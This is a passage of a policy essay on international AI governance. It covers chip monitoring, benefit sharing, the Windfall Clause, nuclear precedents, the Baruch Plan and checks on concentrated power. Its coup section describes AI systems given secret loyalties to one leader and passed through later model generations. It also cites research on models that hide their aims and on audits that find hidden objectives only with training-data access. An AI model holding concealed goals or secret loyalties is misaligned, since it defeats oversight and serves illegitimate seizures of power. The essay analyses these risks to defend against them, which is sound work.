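He includes models that could substantially help to develop more dangerous ones. By that standard, the world may already have lost its easiest opportunity, given how much AI now helps with Anthropic's research. Whether today's models help enough to count is a matter of judgement, and Barnett says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He therefore recommends five preparations now:

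- Governments should find existing AI chips, act against smuggling and require new chips to report their location. Small customers should mostly rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.
- They should keep chipmaking in few hands by controlling exports of the machines.
- They should pay for better ways to monitor chips, strong enough to resist tampering by another state.
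- AI companies should have to report their models' abilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips. Governments should protect employees who report problems and could place permanent inspectors inside companies.
- The United States and China should start exchanging information, for example on where their large data centres are and what their unreleased models can do.

The last three would be useful even if governments never agreed to a pause, partly because each side would learn more about the other's unreleased models.

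The first two would make it easier to check an agreement but would leave most countries more dependent on the United States and China. Brazil, for example, could no longer buy enough chips to run its own copy of an open-weight model, and would have to rent them from a company that another government could order to cut Brazil off. Governments could reduce this risk by putting some of the large, monitored data centres in countries such as Brazil and guaranteeing those countries notice and a hearing before anyone withdrew access. Inspectors could still do their work, because they need to know where the chips are but don't need them all to be in the countries that build frontier AI.

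## Would the countries and companies ahead share the benefits?

A monitored data centre in Brazil would help Brazilians only as long as foreign companies kept supplying it with chips and models. Those companies, and the governments that can overrule them, might continue the supply because it is profitable, because they want something else from Brazil, or because they care about Brazilians. The first reason would last only while Brazil could pay, and the second only while it had something they wanted.

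### What the leaders could share, and why they might

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three things that a country could receive:

- *Development resources* include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models.
- *Access* means the use of finished systems, through an app, a connection to a company's servers or a downloaded model.
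- *Money* could come from AI companies' profits or from the taxes they pay.

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since a government can spend it on AI, clinics or roads. Only development resources help a country build its own AI, and each is of little use without the others. A university can't do much with donated chips if it has no engineers or reliable electricity.

Some people who favour sharing want to reduce poverty. Others want poorer countries to have technological self-determination, the ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. Leading states may also share out of self-interest, for example to win allies, customers or support for safety rules. These motives can conflict. A donor who cares only about poverty will pay for a clinic's internet connection whichever country's AI the clinic uses, but a government competing with China may refuse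 if the clinic would use Chinese AI.

Dennis and colleagues identify five obstacles. Sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway. It may be too costly for the companies and governments paying for it. It may spread dangerous abilities or intensify the race. Leading states may hold back whatever they consider strategically valuable, and may use what they share to coerce recipients.

### How large the existing schemes are

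Most schemes so far are small. The first four rows below come from Dennis and colleagues and mainly show sums donors announced, which may differ from what they spent.

| Scheme | What it offers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 in Kenya | Digital infrastructure and support for local developers | $1 billion |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | Training and wider access | $100 million |
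| Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and African partners | AI projects for African development | $100 million |
| US Export-Import Bank | Finance for buying American AI | Nearly $8 million from 2020 to September 2023 |
| Proposed UN Global Fund on AI | Skills, data and affordable computing power | $3 billion target |

The UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund in 2024, and Secretary-General António Guterres announced the $3 billion target in February 2026. Contributions would be voluntary. If the fund spent nothing on buildings, electricity or teachers, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100 chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. All developing countries together would then have about 8% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 from the fund. China's training pledge is also modest, at 1,000 places a year. The American export programme could provide much more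 money, but it finances purchases of American products.

Companies can share access by charging less in poorer countries. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That was at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries, and no leading developer had introduced a sliding scale. In August 2025, OpenAI launched a more limited plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. A low price can make commercial sense in India because it has hundreds of millions of potential customers, but countries with far fewer, such as Malawi, can't count on the same treatment.

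Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, but their record on aid is poor. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. Aid can also fall suddenly. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which had been the world's largest national aid agency.

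From 2019, OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised any profit above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, when profits large enough to exceed the cap had become more likely, it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company. That stake may pay for a great deal of good work, but if OpenAI ever earns profits that large, other shareholders can now keep most of them.

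### A promise to give away windfall profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies make a binding promise, before they are rich, to give away part of any profits so large that they could come only from a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The rates would rise with a company's profits as a share of world output, in brackets like those of an income tax. The proposed rates were illustrative. The last column shows what a company with profits equal to 2% of world output would owe.

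| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket given away | Owed, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 |

The total is 0.209% of world output, or about 10.5% of the company's profits. If world output were $120 trillion, the company would earn $2.4 trillion and give away about $251 billion. Wealthy donor countries gave less than that in foreign aid in 2024, about $212 billion. The company's donation would come to about a dollar a day for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

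A company would have to be extraordinarily profitable to owe that much. Saudi Aramco's record profit in 2022 was about 0.16% of world output. A company with profits of 1% of world output, or $1.2 trillion, would owe only $10.8 billion, less than 1% of what it earned. Under these rates, AI companies could become the most profitable in history and still give away little of their profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might sign because the promise would cost them little in advance. They imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, when it would owe $488 billion a year. After allowing for the wait and the small chance of success, they estimated the promise would cost $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a mathematical model to examine a further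 advantage, which is that companies have less to gain by taking risks to win the prize if each would have to give part of it away.

The same reasoning explains why companies become less likely to sign as AI improves. At a 20% chance of success, the promise in that example would cost 20 times as much, about $13 billion, if the payments were still decades away. The actual cost would be higher because the payments would be due much sooner.

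Taxes would be harder to escape and more democratic than the clause, but governments usually spend them at home, while money from the clause could go abroad. However, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company might be excused from donating if its taxes and donations together became too high. If the United States raised taxes on AI profits, money that would have gone to Kenyans might then go to Americans. Companies might also move profits through subsidiaries to stay below the clause's thresholds, and someone would have to decide who received the donations.

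### Whether markets already spread AI

Ordinary sales and free apps already bring a good deal of AI to poorer countries, which makes deliberate sharing matter less. Microsoft (2026) estimates how many people of working age used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or other content), using anonymised data from its own systems and adjusting for differences in devices and internet access. The table combines Microsoft's 2025 figures with those in its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and in a Chinese news report on the following quarter, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The "Global North" consists mainly of richer countries and the "Global South" of poorer ones.

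| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, which is true in percentage points. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the ratio between them hardly changed and poorer countries are not catching up. If use in the South kept rising at its recent rate in percentage points, it would reach the North's current level in four or five years.

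Anthropic's data on the use of its model, Claude, show a similar pattern. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* quotes the company's finding that low-use countries were not catching up and high-use countries were not pulling away. The differences between countries are much larger than in Microsoft's figures. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* from September 2025, people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the country's working-age population would predict and people in Nigeria 0.2 times as much, a 23-fold difference per person.

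Income accounts for much of this, but not all. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that 1% higher income per person goes with 0.7% more use of Claude. By that estimate, people in a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much (10^0.7). Strauss reanalysed the data and found that income did not explain the differences among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Thailand, for instance, is richer than most of the Global South, but the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that Microsoft puts its rate of AI use at 13.4%, below the Global South's average. Governments in such countries may therefore be able to raise AI use before their countries become rich.

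Language is one obstacle that the leading countries and companies could work on. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, AI use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where people mostly speak languages that have little data for training AI. The report also estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they need to use AI at all, so a cheaper subscription would not help them.

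These figures are rough. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft has limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China, where many people use other companies' products. A person who asked a chatbot one question also counts the same as an engineer who runs AI agents all day. Anthropic (2026) found that people mostly used Claude for work, but that its use for coursework was highest in the lowest-income countries. Coursework may bring benefits later, but it is different from a company using AI to expand.

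### What access achieved in Sierra Leone

A trial in Sierra Leone suggests that AI can be valuable even in a very poor country. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) reports a randomised trial in which teachers led pupils in using the company's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. That gain would move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

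The tutor raised scores but widened the gap within the classroom, because pupils who were already stronger gained the most. The company that makes the tutor reported the result, and eight weeks is too short to show whether the gains last.

American trials were less encouraging. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found that pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools seldom used an AI tutor and made small gains, similar to those from the same lessons without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that access to a tutor lowered grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations. The way teachers and students use a tutor seems to matter at least as much as whether they have one, and a sharing scheme that paid only for subscriptions would not address how they use it.

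The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* concludes that weak electricity supply, skills, management and institutions limit what countries gain from AI. It recommends cheap "small AI", built for particular tasks and adapted to local languages, over trying to build frontier models. This advice is sensible for a ministry with a tight budget, but following it would do little for a country's bargaining power.

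### The Invisibility Hypothesis

Growing use of chatbots might also hide a decline in people's economic importance. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, argue that banks, insurers, buyers and governments will increasingly let AI decide whom to deal with. These systems work best with people who have stable identities, recorded transactions and measurable output. Many people in the Global South work informally and leave few such records.

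A market trader in Lagos who deals in cash could slowly lose access to credit, insurance and suppliers, even if no machine takes her job and her customers still value her work. An automated lender that cannot estimate her risk would turn her down. Without a loan, she would make fewer recorded purchases, so the next lender would have even less information about her.

In the worst case that Lechuga López and Lara describe, AI and robots eliminate the need for labour from poor regions. Colonial powers exploited people because they needed their work, but the owners of advanced AI might ignore people in these regions, except to take their land and minerals. In the best case, expertise becomes so cheap that it no longer matters where someone was born. Lechuga López and Lara think the most likely outcome is a more extreme version of the present, in which elites in poor countries stay connected to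 the AI economy and everyone else slowly drops out.

They don't test the hypothesis, and the data on use can't settle it, because a trader may use a chatbot every day and still be unable to get a loan. AI could also have the opposite effect, by learning to assess people from unusual records. Mobile payments in Kenya, for example, have already given many people without bank accounts a history that lenders can use. Researchers could compare lending to informal workers before and after banks adopt AI. If approvals fell for people without formal records while chatbot use kept rising, the hypothesis would look much stronger.

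It also weakens the bargaining position of poor countries. A government that wants access to their markets will offer something in return, but if those markets no longer matter to it, poor countries can only rely on its generosity.

### What earlier promises delivered

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, shows how a trade of technology for restraint can work. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check that they comply. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members able to share it promise to help. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

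Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and few have built nuclear weapons since. The treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear technology probably wasn't the main reason. Many members had never wanted a bomb, while others, such as South Korea, abandoned their plans under American pressure and relied on American protection instead. The help has also been modest. The IAEA's main fund for technical projects aims to raise roughly €100 million a year in voluntary contributions.

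The nuclear powers have kept their weapons, and Dennis and colleagues note that members increasingly resent the resulting inequality. Countries that stayed out have sometimes received the reward anyway. India never signed the treaty and tested bombs in 1974 and 1998, yet in 2008 supplier countries agreed to sell it reactors and fuel. Members also dispute what the treaty promised them. Iran has long argued that its right to peaceful technology covers uranium enrichment, which can also produce material for a bomb. Under an AI treaty, a government could similarly argue that its right to beneficial AI includes training large models.

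COVAX is a less encouraging precedent for sharing something scarce. The World Health Organization and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines and distribute them fairly. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered just under one billion. At that point, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023.

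Rich countries made their own deals with manufacturers and took most of the early vaccine supply. COVAX's most important supplier was a factory in India, and when infections surged there in early 2021, the Indian government held back exports to protect its own people. COVAX had contracts with suppliers but no power to enforce them against a government. Foreign customers of Anthropic's models were in a similar position when an American order interrupted their service in June 2026.

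AI is easier to share than vaccines in one respect, because a company can copy a model at almost no cost. But the chips that run the copies are scarce, and a government facing an emergency would probably reserve them for its own hospitals and armed forces. Sharing is most likely to fail when AI is most valuable, because the countries and companies ahead will then most want to keep it for themselves.

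Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that poorer countries already give researchers access to genetic resources, which can include samples of new viruses, but usually fail to get a fair share of the resulting medical products. They expect the rivalry between the United States and China to shape how AI is shared, and the sharing to strengthen both countries. They suggest that countries such as India, which AI companies want as a market, press for deals that include the means to develop AI as well as the right to use it.

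### How sharing can spread danger or dependence

India made the plutonium for its 1974 bomb in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Shared AI could be misused in a similar way, since a model that helps a laboratory design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. Sharing can also bring more developers to the frontier, and each new competitor may pressure the others to shorten their safety tests.

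A provider can reduce these dangers by keeping control of what it shares, but this makes the recipient more dependent.

| What a country receives | Can the provider take it back? | Could it spread dangerous abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on a company's servers | Yes, immediately | Less easily, because the company can block and monitor requests |
| Cloud computing credits | Yes, immediately | Yes, but the provider can watch for large training runs |
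| Its own chips | Not directly, but they wear out | Yes |
| An open-weight model | No | Yes, permanently |
| Yearly payments | Future payments only | Very little |
| Internet cables and power lines | No | Very little |

The terms a donor sets can also create dependence. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a donor that requires a country to use one company's cloud or forbids it from developing competing models. They compare this to green technology projects under the Kyoto Protocol, where intellectual property clauses sometimes kept recipients from adapting the equipment to local conditions.

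The options in the last two rows of the table avoid most of the trade-off. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and AI for particular public services. These pose little danger and do not require a grand agreement. Leading states also have selfish reasons to share defensive tools. The United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, because a collision in orbit would threaten its own satellites. It could share warnings about software flaws for the same reason, since an attack on a bank in Nairobi can spread to one in New York.

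### When sharing could persuade states to join an agreement

A government might accept limits on AI in return for a share of the benefits. Suppose joining would cost a country *G*, including whatever it might have gained from its own AI, and the promised benefits are worth *B*. If it sees a probability *k* that the benefits will actually arrive, it should join when

*kB* > *G*.

Brazil has no frontier AI programme to give up. If it gave up something worth 5 to join and was promised benefits worth 10, it would need to be just over 50% sure the promise would be kept. China would give up much more. If it gave up something worth 80 for promised benefits worth 100, it would need to be more than 80% sure. It would also have to trust a rival that could become powerful enough to break the promise without consequences.

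Leading states could make their promises more believable by paying early. Before members accept any limits, leading states could put money into a fund that those members control, or build data centres in the members' countries. States could also proceed in small steps. China might pause a project without dismantling it, see whether the agreed chips or payments arrived, and restart if they did not. This would also protect the United States, which could stop paying if inspectors found a secret training run.

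What the leaders share matters as much as how much they share. Money can make losing the race less frightening without helping the loser catch up. Sharing technology may intensify the race. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which it narrows the gap, so that a country that had given up sees a chance of winning and starts to race again. A deal with a serious competitor should therefore offer income, medicine and protection before training methods, unless inspectors can check how the competitor uses those methods.

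Some offers of this kind would really be threats. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for obedience. For example, if Washington offered easier chip licences to countries that joined an AI agreement, it would be asking Brazil to join in return for chips it could buy more freely before the November 2026 rule. Brazil would gain more from an offer that added to what it already had and left it no worse off if it refused.

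Brazil might accept an offer of money, services and guaranteed access to chips. China probably would not, because accepting would leave it dependent on American goodwill. In return for giving up its own frontier programme, China would want a say over how the United States built and used the most powerful systems, which would require the United States to share control as well as benefits.

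## Would shared control prevent concentrated power or only move it?

If the United States shared control of its AI with China or anyone else, the power to dominate others would pass to whoever ran the shared institution. To stop a race, that institution would have to find and close secret projects anywhere in the world, even against the will of a superpower. An institution that could do that could probably make governments obey it on other matters too.

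This worry dates back to the atomic bomb. The British magazine The Spectator (June 1946) commented that inspecting atomic plants would not be enough, and that real control implied "an authority to which every State must surrender sovereign rights". The AI proposal closest to such an authority is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which calls for one international facility with a monopoly on developing advanced AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that a "CERN for AI" could be one of the largest expansions of international organisations' power in history. In the worst case, an oppressive government could use such a project to monopolise the technology.

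### How an AI project could become a government

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe in *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) how the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government, even if nobody planned it.

Someone has to decide what an AGI should do when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then have final authority over every system the project built. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build its own army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. The board itself would decide whether to give up any of this power, for instance by publishing the models.

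The argument assumes that people can make AI do what they want and that progress will be fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. MacAskill and Hadshar think this is likely enough to plan for, but they also think competitors might soon catch up and existing governments might cope.

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its own government has an army and could take the company over. Other countries could resist a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A joint project would be harder to resist, since its members would have more combined military power and might control the whole chip supply chain. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a joint project, because if one member government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

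They also prefer a coalition of democracies to a project that every country governs. Part of their reasoning concerns the range of moral views in charge. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

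The comparison may be a reasonable measure of moral diversity, but it is a poor measure of domination, because a Brazilian with no vote depends on the board's goodwill whether the board represents one person or 700 million.

The coalition's votes would have fixed weights, because if votes depended on population, a country could gain control by creating large numbers of digital citizens. But fixed weights could become unfair as populations changed. MacAskill and Hadshar also want the first arrangement to expire after a set number of years, because they think people could design a much better one after more thought and with AGI to help.

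### Seizing power without soldiers

The checks inside a joint project depend on its member governments staying democratic. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy.

Today even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. In 1973 the American attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers have often refused to join coups. If AI could do all these jobs, a leader would no longer need people to cooperate.

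Davidson and colleagues estimate how large such an artificial workforce could be. They expect the biggest AI company to have about 10²³ operations a second by 2030, and put the human brain at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

copies at human speed. Because the copies would never sleep, even a million would do the work of about five million people. The whole world has about 20 million full-time research workers.

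A leader could use AI to take power openly. Suppose a country replaces soldiers with robots during a military crisis, and its president insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without deciding which takes priority. Some robots might then obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could tell the company's research AIs to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to later ones, until the army bought a secretly loyal system. Even without military robots, someone with sole access to the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons design could use it to gain power. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

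All this would require AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues published the report. Researchers have already built simple models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. They have also tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a model. Teams that could see the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Audits can therefore work if auditors have enough access, but a leader who had planted a secret loyalty would try to deny them that access.

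A coup in the leading AI country could also threaten other countries, because the new rulers might use its lead in AI to control them. Brazilians and Germans therefore have an interest in whether American checks on power survive, though they can't vote in American elections.

### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone build a secret loyalty into an AI. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent developers, so that one compromised company could not control the whole force. They say no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.

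To enforce these rules, developers would divide the training work among separate teams and have more than one person review all code. They would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model to reveal any later change to its weights. Independent auditors would examine both the training data and the model.

Other people would also need access to powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues want AI that gives strategic advice to be widely available, so that a president's opponents have advice as good as the president's. They would give AI with strong hacking skills first to the people who protect important computer systems, and have several government bodies supervise AI for designing weapons. Legislators from all major parties would know what the most capable systems could do.

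A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government can't change the terms of a contract by itself, and that people who would lose influence would resist. They also think many leaders would seize power only if an easy chance came up, so safeguards could prevent most attempts even if they could be broken. But they acknowledge that war, or the threat of it, could lead governments to deploy AI hastily and with little scrutiny. A race between the United States and China would create that kind of pressure, so slowing the race might also help protect democracy at home.

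### What happened when the United States offered to share the bomb

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines this attempt at international control for lessons about AI.

The offer began with the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which drew heavily on the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The plants would be in many countries, so that if the Authority collapsed, no single country would inherit them all. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages.

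President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Baruch left mining to private companies and added harsher enforcement. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said no great power should be able to veto it. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge and have the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that it could recognise cheating. The United States would stop making bombs only after the controls were working.

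Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, offered a plan that reversed the order.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First major step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When the US gives up its bombs | After controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | National governments |
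| Who punishes violators | Other countries, with no veto | Each country under its own laws, and the Security Council, with a veto |
| Who is worse off if the other side quits early | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its secrets | The United States, which has destroyed its bombs |

The Soviet Union had good reason to distrust the order of steps in America's Baruch Plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that Moscow's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium supplies. The plan would have made Moscow disclose both the research and the supplies before the United States gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have taken the information and walked away.

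Summerscales (2026) adds in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Soviet leaders did not want Western inspectors in their country and thought the United States already had an unfair advantage in the Security Council. They had also never stopped working on a bomb. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

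American officials had their own reasons to keep the bomb. According to OSTI's *International control*, an official American history, they saw it as protection against Soviet troops in Europe while American forces were going home. Many also expected the monopoly to last for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb the following year.

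On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946), to approve a report containing Baruch's main demands. But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the United States never gave up its bombs. It had fewer than 20 in 1947, and by 1959 the superpowers' combined stockpile was over 10,000.

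### What the Baruch Plan suggests about AI

Baruch and Gromyko each wanted the other side to take the larger risk first. Smaller steps would have reduced this risk, but some concessions can't be divided or reversed. The Soviet Union, for example, could not have taken back the locations of its atomic plants once American planners knew them. In an AI agreement, a country could stop sending chips or payments if its partner cheated, but it could not take back model weights or training methods. The leading country might therefore be more willing to share hardware under joint supervision before it shared weights or methods.

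The veto dispute, by contrast, may not have mattered much. Wallace and others noted that if a country broke the treaty, the rest could respond however they liked, including by going to war, regardless of any vote in the Security Council. But Baruch had told the public so often that the issue was essential that he had little room to compromise.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy, because each side needed more information than the other could safely reveal. This is one case, and some differences make shared control easier for AI while others make it harder. Today's great powers know more about each other than the superpowers did in 1946, and their interests conflict less. But AI is harder to monitor than atomic plants, and private companies own most of it. The leader in AI also has more reason to keep control. More bombs added little to a country's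 security once it could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, but AI has no obvious point at which getting further ahead stops being useful.

Spreading the machines around the world would also protect members less than it might have in 1946. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need up to 12 months to make a bomb, which would have given others some time to respond. A country that seized a data centre while a model was running there could use the model the same day.

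Governments eventually settled for much less than Baruch had proposed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but does not own the world's uranium or its dangerous plants. It has too little power to rule the world, but it also couldn't stop North Korea from building a bomb. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a powerful monopoly.

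### Whom each safeguard restrains

A safeguard that works against one kind of ruler may be useless against another.

| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | Whom it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Voting rules in a joint project | The largest member, when it needs others' votes | A member that seizes the machines, or all the members acting together |
| Split keys | Anyone who wants to unlock a stored model without enough partners | Whoever controls a computer on which the model is already running |
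| Published rules for AI behaviour | Users and officials who give the AI orders | People who can retrain it or use a version without the rules |
| Legislatures and courts | Presidents and companies in their own country | Leaders who harm only foreigners, or who no longer need officials to obey |
| A company trust or founders' share | Outside shareholders, and sometimes managers | The government, and whoever holds the controlling votes |

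Voting rules and split keys are mainly ways for governments to restrain each other. As the figures for MacAskill's project showed, a small change in who may vote can leave the United States almost unchecked. Neither would protect countries outside the project if its members agreed to exploit them.

Published rules for AI models could restrain a president or a company's customers. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access models, explains how Claude should weigh conflicting aims and forbids it to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. Outsiders can compare the document with what the model does, but Anthropic can change the text. The document also generally puts safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. That priority makes sense while models may have hidden flaws. It would be less reassuring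 if the overseers were planning a coup, although a model can refuse to take part without resisting correction.

A legislature could restrain the people who write the rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make an American government AGI project safer, without recommending one. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block important decisions, such as training a new model. Staff could raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would plan for an attempted takeover from inside.

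Her proposal for emergency warnings is modeled on an American intelligence system that began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast warning to the president would help if an AI system had escaped, but not if the president were the threat. Legislators would therefore have to receive the warning too, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for information about new capabilities.

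Congress would also have to act early. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a president might be able to use an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

A company's structure mostly determines who controls it. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) describes the arrangement in Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. A single share, held through the seven co-founders' holding company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders can give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged, without losing that vote. It ends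 only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

This arrangement prevents investors from forcing Anthropic to put profit before safety. It also gives a few people lasting control over a company whose models governments increasingly depend on. The trust could restrain the founders through the board, but its powers can be changed, so its strength depends on who would have to agree. Neither the trustees nor the founders answer to voters in any country, and neither group could have prevented the American order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos in June.

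### One centre of power or several

If every safeguard has gaps, several AI projects that can check each other may be better than one. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single project unless it is needed to reduce other dangers. When one project is far ahead, nobody else has the skill to find secret loyalties in its systems. The army and civil service would also depend on one supplier, and without competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* also concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralisation is probably harmful overall because it concentrates power.

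The usual reply is that caution is harder to maintain with several projects than with one. Each project has a reason to hurry, and all of them must agree before any can safely slow down. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, which mostly argues against letting one project win, accepts that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

Suppose each AI project has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to seize power, and a separate 10% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. If one project outside such control is enough to stop a takeover, adding projects makes a takeover less likely but a catastrophic accident more likely.

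| Number of projects | Chance that all are captured | Chance that at least one causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These invented numbers show why someone who mainly fears a dictator will want several projects, while someone who mainly fears an accident will want only one. A race would make accidents more likely than the table shows, because hurried projects take more risks. The capture column understates the risk if one project gets so far ahead that the others can't stop it.

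Dividing AI development among several projects offers less protection if the same person could capture them all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can check each other's systems and compete for customers, which offers some protection against an ambitious chief executive. But all three are subject to American law. A president who used emergency powers to take control of one could probably take the others, so competition among them does little to protect foreigners from the American government.

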